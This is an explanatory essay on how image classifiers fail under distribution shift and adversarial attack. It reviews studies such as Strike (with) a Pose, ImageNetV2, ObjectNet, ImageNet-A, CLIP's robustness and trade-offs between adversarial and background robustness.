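The phrase comes from the headline in Quanta Magazine, which reasonably summarised how four networks behaved on one test. Hermann and colleagues got much the same result from their own ResNet-50 with standard training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) still lists texture bias among the weaknesses that can come from training a network on category labels alone. But the headline is wrong about AI in general, because models trained in other ways follow shape more often than texture on the same images, and some can recognise an object purely from the arrangement of its parts.

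Critics can still use the original result against a particular network, because a program that classifies a cat as an elephant by its skin is using a different rule from ours. But the result doesn't show that neural networks are unable to represent shape. Even for the networks of 2018, the evidence supports only the claim that they gave small local patterns more weight than people do.

Relying on texture is not always a fault. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on aerial and satellite images to recognise things like fields and residential areas. These networks relied on texture much more than networks trained on everyday photographs did. A field can have almost any outline, so its surface pattern is often the best way to identify it from above.

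## Rotated buses, misplaced elephants and household photographs as cases of distribution shift

Surface pattern is more useful for identifying fields in aerial photographs than for identifying cats, so a network's accuracy depends partly on where its pictures come from. The overturned bus and the elephant in the living room, which critics and reporters used as examples in 2018 and 2019, come from two studies of how networks handle pictures that differ from their training data. Both studies also involved some searching for inputs that cause errors, so they are partly attacks.

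### Buses in every possible pose

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, bought about 100 3D models of objects and kept the 30 that looked most realistic. Twenty were vehicles, such as a school bus, and ten were things found in streets, such as a traffic light. They rendered each object against a plain background so that the surroundings could not affect how the network, Inception-v3, classified it. Inception-v3 classifies about 77 percent of ImageNet's pictures correctly. It recognised 83 percent of the rendered images when the objects stood upright at ordinary distances, so the images were realistic enough to test it.

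The researchers then picked poses at random, allowing any rotation and distances from very close to far away. For the median object, the network classified 3.09 percent of the images correctly.

That figure is an average over many poses that nobody would photograph. The network's correct answers were mostly for objects near the camera, so some of the errors probably came from objects that looked very small. The main experiments include no measure of human accuracy, and Alcorn and colleagues call classifying an arbitrary pose "an ill-posed task".

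Their results on small changes are harder to explain away. They took poses that the network got right and varied one thing at a time. Tipping an object forwards or backwards by about 8 degrees could be enough to cause an error, and so could moving it two pixels sideways. Nobody stops recognising a fire engine because it has tilted by 8 degrees. (Many of the starting poses were already odd, though, and the network's median confidence in its correct answers was only 0.41.)

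In a separate experiment, the researchers chose a wrong label and adjusted the pose to raise that label's score. They used estimated slopes to guide the adjustments, much as an attacker uses the gradient. This produced the chosen label in 92 percent of attempts, compared with 78 percent for random search. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places the study on the boundary between adversarial robustness and generalisation to new kinds of data. The searcher has an attacker's goal and full access to the network, but can change the pose by any amount.

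A search for the worst pose and a test on typical poses measure different things. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 buses a car meets are in ordinary views and one is in a random pose. With the accuracies above, the network's average falls only from 83.23 to 83.15 percent. If an attacker chooses the pose, accuracy falls to zero. A carmaker should still worry about the one bus in 1,000 because a mistake about a bus on its side would be especially dangerous, but that concern is about the consequences of a failure rather than how often the network fails.

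Other networks failed on the same drawings. Of those that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence, AlexNet and ResNet-50 also got more than 99 percent wrong, and a detector trained on a different dataset got about 75 percent wrong. Retraining helped mainly with familiar objects. After AlexNet had trained on random poses of the 30 objects, its error rate on them fell from 99.67 to 6.7 percent. On seven other objects from the same categories, it fell only from 99.81 to 89.2 percent. The network had apparently learned what those particular buses and taxis look like from every side but little about buses and taxis in general, though 30 objects may be too few to learn that from.

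### An elephant in the living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, tested object detectors rather than classifiers. They cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it into a picture of a living room and moved it around. The detector missed the elephant in some places and labelled it a chair in one. It also missed a cup and a book that it had detected before, and relabelled a chair as a couch.

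To see how common this was, the researchers pasted objects into 29 pictures and moved them in steps of five pixels. They compared the boxes and labels for the original objects before and after, and counted a position as affected if the average overlap fell below a threshold. With a threshold of one half, 20.6 percent of positions were affected. But a pasted elephant can cover a cup, which would make the cup hard for people to see too. When the researchers excluded positions where the pasted object covered more than 20 percent of any original object, the figure fell to 6.7 percent. When they excluded positions with any covering, it fell to 4.5 percent. Most of the effect therefore came from pasted objects hiding original ones, but some pasted objects changed the results without covering anything.

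Rosenfeld and colleagues stress, correctly, that they needed no optimisation to find these errors. But a typical picture had about a thousand positions, and they chose their most striking illustrations by ranking the positions by how many new categories appeared, so those illustrations show the detector near its worst. Even without any overlap, a failure rate of 4.5 percent per position would produce about 45 failures in 1,000 positions.

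The pictures are also unusual because elephants seldom stand in living rooms and cut-out objects have unnaturally sharp edges. Copying an object to another place in its own picture avoided the odd combination, but strange labels still appeared. For example, a cow's foot near a television was labelled a "remote".

The best evidence in "The Elephant in the Room" about the cause of these errors comes from a partly hidden cat that a detector labelled "zebra". Blacking out everything outside the box around the cat did not change the label. Also blacking out everything inside the box except the cat changed it to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". Features from the surroundings evidently affected the label, as Tsotsos's account of interfering features predicts.

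Newer detectors can fail in similar ways. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used an image generator to add objects to photographs of roads. One detector, Grounding DINO, takes a written description of the objects to find. Whether it missed an object depended more on the object's location than on what the object was.

### A second ImageNet

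ImageNetV2 is a set of new photographs in which nothing was moved or pasted. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built it for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* to test how well a network's ImageNet score predicts its accuracy on new pictures of the same kind. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, using photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as ImageNet's. Online workers saw grids of 48 candidates and selected those that showed, for example, a teapot. The final set has 10,000 pictures, ten for each category.

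Every network did worse on it, mostly by 11 to 14 points. The best fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent and AlexNet from 56.5 to 44.0. One might suspect that years of competition had tuned the networks to the old test pictures. In that case the newest networks, which had the most opportunity for tuning, should have lost the most. In fact the better networks lost slightly less, and the ranking hardly changed. The new accuracy followed a straight line:

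$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2.$$

Recht and colleagues suspected that the new pictures were slightly harder, and traced this to the share of workers who had selected each picture. They built three versions of the test set from the same candidate pictures and checked all the labels by hand.

| Version | Average share of workers who selected a picture | Average change in accuracy (points) |
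|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original ImageNet | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Each picture selected by at least 70 percent | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Most often selected | 0.93 | +2.1 |

Changing how strictly people chose correctly labelled photographs moved accuracy by about 14 points, as much as the full range of accuracy among the networks that came after AlexNet.

They also suggested a simple model of how this could produce such a regular pattern. Each network $j$ has a skill $s_j$, and the difficulty of the pictures follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. The network's accuracy is then

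$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the bell curve's cumulative distribution. Suppose the new pictures are harder by the amount that takes the best network from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, with the same spread. The formula then predicts about 42 percent for AlexNet, close to the actual 44. A small, uniform increase in difficulty is enough to explain most of the pattern.

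Part of the drop may come from the way the pictures were matched. With about ten votes per picture, some pictures get a high share by luck. This happens more often among unsorted search results than among pictures that ImageNet's makers had already approved, so the new pictures were less clear on average than ImageNet pictures with the same share of votes. Correcting for this, Logan Engstrom and others estimated in 2020 that the real drop was less than 3.6 points.

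Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, trained five people to use all 1,000 categories. These people were equally accurate on the old and new pictures, while every network was less accurate on the new ones. On the 590 categories of objects, people beat the best network by 4 percentage points on ImageNet and by about 10 on ImageNetV2.

### Household objects at odd angles

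ImageNetV2 was meant to resemble ImageNet, but Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built ObjectNet to remove regularities that a network could exploit, such as people's habit of photographing chairs upright and from the front. They paid 5,982 online workers to photograph objects in their homes. A phone app told each worker which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera, all chosen at random. The researchers never showed an example of the object, because workers might have looked for one like it. About half of the 95,824 photographs failed the checks, often because workers without the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. That left 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

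On household photographs of objects from categories shared with ImageNet, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. ResNet-152 got 29 percent right. Its accuracy varied by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between the best and worst rotations, and 15 between the best and worst camera angles. Barbu and colleagues report that using only the favourable conditions restored most of the lost accuracy. Seven people scored around 95 percent in a preliminary test.

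In *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, Ali Borji objected that the researchers had given whole cluttered scenes to networks designed to label a single object. In a follow-up, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), he argued that the drop might have occurred only because ImageNet networks were trained on individual objects. His complaint is fair as to the size of the drop, since a network that labels the table under a teapot may still be able to recognise the teapot. But according to Taori and colleagues, a substantial drop remained after Borji's corrections.

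Barbu and colleagues also tried training a new last layer, which had worked well for birds on misleading backgrounds. With 16 ObjectNet pictures per category, ResNet-152's accuracy rose from 29 to 45 percent, and with 64 it rose only to 50 percent. The earlier layers may not have held enough information about unusual views for any new last layer to use. That would be a more serious failure than giving the wrong weight to background features such as grass.

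### Photographs that a network had already got wrong

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A by choosing pictures for their difficulty. They downloaded photographs in 200 categories and discarded any that a ResNet-50 could recognise. Graduate students then picked 7,500 clear pictures from the rest. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the filter, 1,452 made a shortlist with more varied errors, and the students selected 80, about one in a thousand of the original set.

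A freshly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17 percent of ImageNet-A images correctly. Networks usually get at least 90 percent on ordinary pictures of the same categories, and Hendrycks and colleagues put their students' accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90 percent. The networks' errors included associating snow with shovels and wood with nails, and labelling pictures of a swimming alligator "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

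The title is confusing because nobody altered the pictures, but selecting them works rather like an attack. A score of 2 percent on the hardest thousandth of dragonfly photographs is a very poor measure of how often a network misses a dragonfly. However, the pictures were also difficult for networks that had played no part in choosing them, which shows that different networks share weaknesses.

Selecting pictures that networks get wrong can also pick up mislabeled pictures, because a correct answer counts as a failure when the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured this effect on ImageNetV2. Thirty-six models averaged 72 percent accuracy on the whole set, 23 percent on pictures selected by a strict filter for failure, and 45 percent on the selected pictures whose labels people had verified. ImageNet-A's makers checked their pictures by hand, which should have reduced the problem.

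### Computed snow and blur

All this collecting takes months, so researchers often edit existing pictures instead. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C, the corruption test that Geirhos and colleagues used on their stylised networks. A program applies its 15 corruptions to ImageNet's own test pictures at five strengths. The measure is an average over corruptions $c$ from a set $C$,

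$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\Pr(f(c(x))=y)\big],$$

where $f$ is the classifier. Unlike worst-case error, this average uses the same changes for every network.

The final score compares a network's errors with AlexNet's, which are set at 100. ResNet-50 scores 76.7, meaning it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on the damaged pictures. On clean pictures it makes only 55 percent as many (an error rate of 23.9 percent against 43.5 percent). Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the newer networks did better on damaged pictures mainly because they were more accurate overall, and had hardly become more robust in any other sense.

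### Separating robustness from accuracy

Taori and colleagues expressed that distinction as a formula. They illustrate the need for it with two models. The first scores 80 percent on the standard test and 75 percent on shifted pictures, and the second scores 90 and 76. The second model is one point better on the shifted pictures, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. Ranking the models only by their accuracy on shifted pictures would hide this larger drop.

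They therefore asked how a model does compared with ordinary models of the same standard accuracy. Write $\text{acc}_1$ and $\text{acc}_2$ for a model's accuracy on the standard and shifted tests. Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with standard accuracy $x$ typically reach, which the researchers estimated by fitting a line through many such models. Effective robustness is the surplus:

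$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

Suppose ordinary models that score 80 percent on the standard test get 70 percent on the shifted one, and those that score 90 percent get 81 percent. (The 70 and 81 are invented.) The first model's effective robustness is then 5 points, and the second's is −5.

A method with a high surplus isn't necessarily useful, because it could ruin a model's standard accuracy and still leave the model above the line. They also calculated relative robustness, the change in a model's accuracy on the shifted data when the method is applied. A useful method should have both a surplus and a relative robustness above zero.

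"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 models under 213 conditions. The models ranged from AlexNet to networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and 86 of them used a method meant to improve robustness. The conditions included ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, video frames, many image corruptions and adversarial attacks.

For ordinary models, standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Resistance to synthetic changes did little to predict effective robustness, the accuracy a model has beyond what its standard accuracy predicts. Among models with some special training, the correlation between effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and on corruptions was 0.24, and for adversarial attacks it was −0.05. Some individual corruptions, such as blur and brightness changes, tracked the natural shifts better, but training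 on them did not produce substantial effective robustness on new photographs.

On ImageNet-A, unlike the other sets, models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance. Above that level, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 on ImageNet-A. The pictures were chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them, and better networks soon classified many of them correctly, so an extremely low score did not mean that the problem would last.

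Adversarial training did help with video. Two of the test sets consist of short runs of frames that look nearly the same to people, and a model counts as correct on a run only if it gets every frame right. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set and 4.9 on the other. They were steadier from frame to frame, as one might expect of models trained to ignore tiny changes, but they started from a lower accuracy. The accuracy of adversarially trained ResNet-50 models on these runs was still lower than that of the same network with ordinary training, by 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second.

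ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other depictions, was a clearer exception. One adversarially trained model was 22.7 points above the line there, and 5.7 points more accurate than the same model without adversarial training.

Otherwise, only training on larger and more varied datasets helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. The best of these models lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with an expected 8.6. More data alone evidently did not improve robustness, at least at the scales tested. Another model trained on 300 million images gained nothing, and shrinking ImageNet's training set by up to 32 times lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

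### CLIP and pictures from the whole web

In 2021, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI released CLIP, which they had trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with short phrases such as "a photo of a teapot" and picks the best match, so it needs no training on ImageNet's labels. The largest version was as accurate on ImageNet as ResNet-101, an ordinary network, but far more accurate on the other sets. The table gives percentages of correct answers, with a 2025 model for comparison.

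| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 76.2 | 64.3 | 32.6 | 2.7 |
| CLIP, largest version (2021) | 76.2 | 70.1 | 72.3 | 77.1 |
| Perception Encoder, largest version (2025) | 85.4 | 80.2 | 88.2 | 92.6 |

Recht and colleagues' linear fit gives an expected accuracy of 64.4 percent on ImageNetV2 for a model with 76.2 percent on ImageNet. ResNet-101 scores almost exactly that, and CLIP scores nearly 6 points higher. Smaller CLIP models share the advantage. *GRPO-TTA* (2026) lists a mid-sized CLIP with 66.73 percent on ImageNet, well below ResNet-50, but 47.80 percent on ImageNet-A, where ResNet-50 gets about 2 percent.

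Radford and colleagues also found that CLIP's advantage came partly from not having specialised in ImageNet. When they fitted a new last layer to ImageNet's training pictures, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9 points, but its average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly.

Sceptics objected that CLIP might have done well on the shifted test sets because it had seen similar pictures in training. A test set is only "shifted" relative to some training data, and CLIP's 400 million web pictures probably included chairs on their sides, sketches of dogs and near-copies of some test pictures. If that explained its results, CLIP had generalised no better than its predecessors.

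Researchers have tested this by changing the training data. In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues compared five possible causes, including the captions and the size of the collection, and concluded that the variety of the pictures explained most of CLIP's robustness. The next year, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues took a large web collection and removed pictures that closely resembled the test sets, until the rest were no more similar to those sets than ImageNet's training pictures are. A CLIP model trained on the reduced collection lost some accuracy on some of the sets but still did well overall, so those similar pictures were not the main reason for CLIP's robustness.

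In a later, stricter version of the experiment, the same group sorted web pictures into photographs and renditions, such as drawings and paintings, and trained CLIP models only on the photographs. These models did much worse on renditions. So CLIP's skill with drawings came largely from training on drawings, though not necessarily the ones in the test.

I think the sceptics are right about styles and wrong about near-copies.

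### How much of the gap remains

The large accuracy gaps of 2019 have mostly closed for models trained on web-scale collections. Perception Encoder, from Daniel Bolya and colleagues at Meta, is more accurate on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, although those two sets have fewer categories to confuse, which raises its scores on them. Its 88.2 percent on ObjectNet is still below the preliminary 95 percent for people, but the people were asked a slightly different question, namely which objects were in the scene.

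The drop on ImageNetV2 has shrunk less than the others, even though it was the mildest of the shifts. Perception Encoder loses 5.2 points there, about half of what the best network lost in 2019. Better models may not be able to remove the rest if the new pictures really are less clear. On the original ImageNet pictures, networks have overtaken individual people. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) compared two models with the best of Shankar and colleagues' labellers on 1,000 pictures, counting any label that fitted as correct. Both models beat the labeller's overall score of 97.4 percent, though the labeller was still slightly better on objects, at 99.0 percent.

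Unusual poses remained difficult for models for longer. In 2024 Netta Ollikka and colleagues showed people and models objects in strange orientations, providing the human comparison missing from the main experiments with buses. People were excellent at the task. Several leading image networks and versions of GPT-4 and Claude from that time were much worse, but Google's Gemini 1.5 did very well. When people saw the pictures only briefly, their accuracy fell to about the level of the networks, which suggests that people need extra processing time to recognise an upside-down object.

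## Whether curing one failure cures the others

The same weakness could cause networks to fail on elephants in unexpected places, cows on beaches and images with computed noise. If so, fixing it should reduce all of these failures. Several research groups have retrained networks to fix one failure and then measured others, which is a much better test for a shared weakness than judging how similar the mistakes look.

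### The argument for a single cause

In a 2020 paper, Geirhos and colleagues describe many of deep learning's problems as symptoms of shortcut learning. They hope to explain these problems together, as Newton's law of gravity did for tides, the motion of planets and falling objects.

Their argument starts from the fact that ordinary training rewards any pattern that separates the labels, whether it is grass, elephant skin or something too faint for people to see. A network that relies on such a pattern fails when the pattern changes, whether because a different photographer leaves out the grass, style transfer replaces the skin or an attacker reverses the faint pattern. On this view, networks can generalise, but they do so using patterns that nobody intended them to use.

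The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues fits this account well, because a network learned real facts about deer from patterns that people could not see. But Geirhos and colleagues write that adversarial examples can "at least partly" be interpreted as a consequence of shortcut learning. They need the qualification because networks with random parameters, which have not learned any shortcuts, also have adversarial examples.

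*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a spurious cue in the training data and the network learns it as a shortcut. For example, the attacker might add a few pictures that have a small coloured patch and the label "horse". The trained network then labels anything with that patch a horse. Removing the planted pictures before training would prevent this attack, but not the panda attack, which didn't involve tampering with the training data.

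### Attacks and random noise

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a different link, arguing that adversarial examples and errors on noisy pictures are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". They compared attacks with much stronger noise; random noise of the same size as an attack does far less damage.

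For a linear rule, the relationship is exact. Suppose someone adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value in a picture, and the rule gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies wrong. The distance from the original picture to the nearest error is then

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rule gets 1 percent of the noisy copies wrong, the nearest error is only 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. The noise moves a typical value by about 25 brightness steps, while the attack needs only about one step per value.

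Neural networks are not linear, but for most test pictures the nearest error that Ford and colleagues found was about as far away as the formula predicts. In one example, a network labelled 0.1 percent of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. (An attack that could use any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so the formula can be far off for a single picture.)

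Retraining experiments mostly support a link between vulnerability to attack and errors on noisy pictures. Adversarial training, which uses attacked pictures with their correct labels, also made a CIFAR-10 network better on noisy pictures, and training on noisy pictures made networks somewhat harder to attack. Several published defences that only hid the gradient did not help with noise, so testing on noisy pictures is an easy way to detect a false defence. However, one adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small attacks without getting better on noise.

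The benefit did not extend to every kind of damage. On CIFAR-10 pictures with severely reduced contrast, the adversarially trained network got 55.3 percent right, compared with 85.7 percent for the ordinary one. It also did worse than the ordinary network on fog. Ford and colleagues therefore have good evidence that weakness to attacks and weakness to noise are related, but their argument does not cover changes of background, such as a cow on a beach instead of on grass.

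### Two features and one attacker

Protecting a network against attacks can make it rely more on backgrounds, as a small example shows. Suppose a rule uses two numbers, a core feature that comes from the animal and a spurious feature that comes from the background. For a cow on grass, both equal 1. The rule multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and answers "cow" if the score is positive. An animal-only rule has weights (1, 0), and a mixed rule has weights (0.5, 0.5). Both rules give the cow on grass a score of 1.

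Now suppose an attacker can move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.2, so the squares of the two changes add up to at most 1.44. Against the animal-only rule, the attacker lowers the core feature by the full 1.2, which brings the score down to −0.2 and causes an error. Against the mixed rule, the best attack lowers both features by about 0.85, which brings the score down to about 0.15, so the answer is still correct.

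If the cow is on a beach, the spurious feature flips to −1 without any attacker. The animal-only rule still gives a score of 1, but the mixed rule gives 0, which no longer indicates whether the picture shows a cow. Each rule is therefore robust to only one of the two failures.

The result depends on the kind of limit placed on the attack. The table gives the lowest score an attacker can cause under three such limits, and the scores without an attack.

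| Situation | Animal only, weights (1, 0) | Mixed, weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass, no attack | 1 | 1 |
| The two changes add up to at most 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Euclidean distance of at most 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.15 |
| Each feature changes by at most 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Cow on a beach, no attack | 1 | 0 |

Under the first two limits, the attacker has a limited total amount of change to divide among the features, so it helps to use a rule that relies on more of them. When each feature has its own limit, the attacker can also change the background without changing the other features any less, and the mixed rule loses its advantage.

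Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, proved a general version for linear rules that predict a number from features with bell-curve distributions. The spurious features go along with the core ones but add no information once the core ones are known. For a rule with weights $\theta$, the expected worst-case loss is

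$$\Big(1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\Big)\sigma_\theta^2+\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\Big)^2.$$

Here $\sigma_\theta$ is the typical size of the rule's ordinary error, and $\|\theta\|_q$ measures the size of its weights. Without an attacker, $\varepsilon$ is zero, the expression reduces to $\sigma_\theta^2$, and the best rule ignores the spurious features. With an attacker, the weights also add to the loss. If the attacker's change has a Euclidean limit, the size of the weights is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 1 for the animal-only rule and 0.71 for the mixed one. If the change to each feature is limited separately, the size is the sum of the weights (ignoring minus signs), which is 1 for both rules.

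Limiting the change to each feature separately can still favour the background if the spurious feature has a larger scale. Suppose the background feature equals 3 for a cow on grass. A rule that ignores the animal and gives the background a weight of one third has a score of 1, and an attacker who can change each feature by up to 1.2 lowers that score only to 0.6. This rule misclassifies every cow on a beach, but it is much harder to attack than the animal-only rule.

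### Adversarial training and backgrounds in real networks

Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty adversarially trained versions of two standard networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on five benchmarks. Each network was trained against two kinds of attack, one with a limit on the Euclidean size of the change to the image and the other with a limit on the change to each pixel value, at five strengths per kind.

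The clearest evidence comes from ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet objects into nine broad classes and pastes them onto new backgrounds. The test compares a network's accuracy on backgrounds taken from other pictures of the same class with its accuracy on random backgrounds. The ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7 percent of its accuracy when the backgrounds were random. After training against the strongest Euclidean attacks, it lost 18.9 percent. Nine of the ten networks trained against Euclidean attacks lost more than the ordinary network, but only five of the ten trained against the other kind of attack did.

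On Waterbirds, the test with birds on misleading backgrounds, the gap grew for all ten networks with Euclidean training and for six of the ten with the other kind. On two further benchmarks, the researchers added noise either to the object or to its surroundings and compared how much each hurt performance. Euclidean training shifted the networks' reliance towards the surroundings on both benchmarks, while the other kind did so on only one. These differences are roughly what the theory predicts.

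The remaining benchmark, ObjectNet, consists of photographs of household objects. Adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet than ordinary networks did, but about the same share on artificially corrupted pictures. The ObjectNet result is weaker evidence about backgrounds, because ObjectNet changes the angle of the object and the camera as well as the background.

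Shortcuts can even protect a network from attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted most pictures in five CIFAR-10 classes red and most pictures in the other five green, then trained networks on them without any attacks. The more reliably the tint indicated the label, the more accurate the network was under attack on pictures tinted the same way. The tint raised one colour channel by a quarter of its full range, so a small attack could not easily undo it.

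The theory treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input, which they often are not. It also cannot explain why a few larger networks seemed to rely less on backgrounds after training on attacks that limited the change to each input value. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which this can happen. They trained one classifier, used it to compute attacked training data, and trained a second classifier on the result. Such attacks made the second classifier rely less on the spurious feature when that feature was only moderately reliable, but when it was very reliable, this happened only if the core feature was easier to learn. Their experiments used artificial data, but they show that the two kinds of robustness do not always conflict.

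People who use a classifier to count cattle along a coast could make it worse at recognizing them on beaches by training it to resist attacks that nobody is going to make.

### Adversarial training and shape

Adversarial training does, however, reduce texture bias. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, took the test pictures each network had classified correctly, repainted them in the styles of paintings, and measured how many the network still recognised. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, an ordinary network still recognised 7.25 percent, while nine adversarially trained networks recognised between 15 and 21 percent. A deliberately undertrained ordinary network did no better than the fully trained one, so the adversarially trained networks' lower accuracy on unaltered pictures does not explain the gain.

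Another of their tests, on a different collection of pictures, suggests a reason. When they filtered out fine detail, an adversarially trained network still recognised 71.1 percent of the pictures it had got right before, compared with 15.8 percent for the ordinary network. When they kept only the fine detail, the figures were 3.6 and 16.5 percent. Texture is mostly fine detail, which a small attack can easily disrupt, so texture is less useful to a network that learns to resist the attack. The effect may also depend on the type of attack used in training. A network trained against attacks that slightly warp the picture was about as resistant to changes in brightness values as an ordinary network.

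Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, found an even larger effect on the original cue-conflict images. Across three network designs, the average shape bias rose from about 25 percent to 67 percent. However, individual units in the networks had come to detect simpler things, such as smooth patterns and colours. A network can evidently classify objects by shape more often without having units that respond to whole shapes.

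Geirhos and colleagues suggested in 2018 that stylised training made networks more resistant to corruptions because it raised their shape bias. If so, adversarial training should also help, since it raises shape bias too. Chen and colleagues tested this on pictures that both the standard and the adversarially trained versions of a network classified correctly when undamaged. On corrupted versions of these pictures, adversarial training raised AlexNet's accuracy from 35 to 45 percent but lowered GoogLeNet's from 58 to 39 percent and ResNet-50's from 57 to 49 percent.

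### Does shape bias protect against corruptions?

In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the effects of shape and style. They trained small networks on 20 ImageNet classes, using stylised photographs, edge maps (white outlines on black) and combinations of the two. They then trained each network further with ordinary photographs mixed in, and all reached about 87 percent accuracy on ordinary test pictures. The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network labelled by shape and by texture, and its average accuracy on corrupted pictures.

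| Special training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy with corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

Training on edge maps increased the number of shape answers more than training on stylised photographs did, but it made the network slightly worse at handling corrupted images. The network that handled corruptions best gave fewer shape answers than any other specially trained network. Every network trained on stylised pictures became more robust to corruptions, however strongly it preferred shape. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variety of styles made the networks robust and that the higher shape bias was a by-product.

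They also found that an ordinary network already had many of the features it needed. They froze its filters and adjusted only the settings that rescale and shift its features. Adjusting these settings on blurred pictures raised accuracy on blurred pictures from 43 to 77 percent. Adjusting them on stylised pictures roughly doubled the number of shape answers. The network saw the new kind of picture during the adjustment, so these figures do not measure how well it would handle a kind it had not seen. But they agree with the last-layer experiments on birds, where the network also had useful features and gave them too little weight.

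### Measuring several failures in the same models

Most of these studies measured two or three failures in a few networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measured nine qualities, including resistance to attacks, use of backgrounds and shape bias, in 326 models. It also compared matched groups of models that differed mainly in their training.

In the table, the columns for attacks, corruptions and altered pictures show the share of its ordinary accuracy that a model keeps. Altered pictures include drawings, silhouettes and stylised photographs. The background column shows the share of decisions that depend on the object rather than the background. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet.

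| Change in training | Attacks | Corruptions | Altered pictures | Object, not background | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary to adversarial | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.29 → 0.72 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-21k, convolutional networks | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.93 → 0.95 | 0.29 → 0.33 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-21k, transformers | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.42 |
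| Labels to captioned pictures | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.35 → 0.56 |

Adversarial training greatly increased both shape bias and resistance to attacks, and the other changes in its row are small enough to be due to chance. The models' use of backgrounds hardly changed, so the harm that Moayeri and colleagues found may be modest for many adversarially trained models. Training on captioned pictures, as in CLIP, gave excellent results on altered pictures but, if anything, made models easier to attack.

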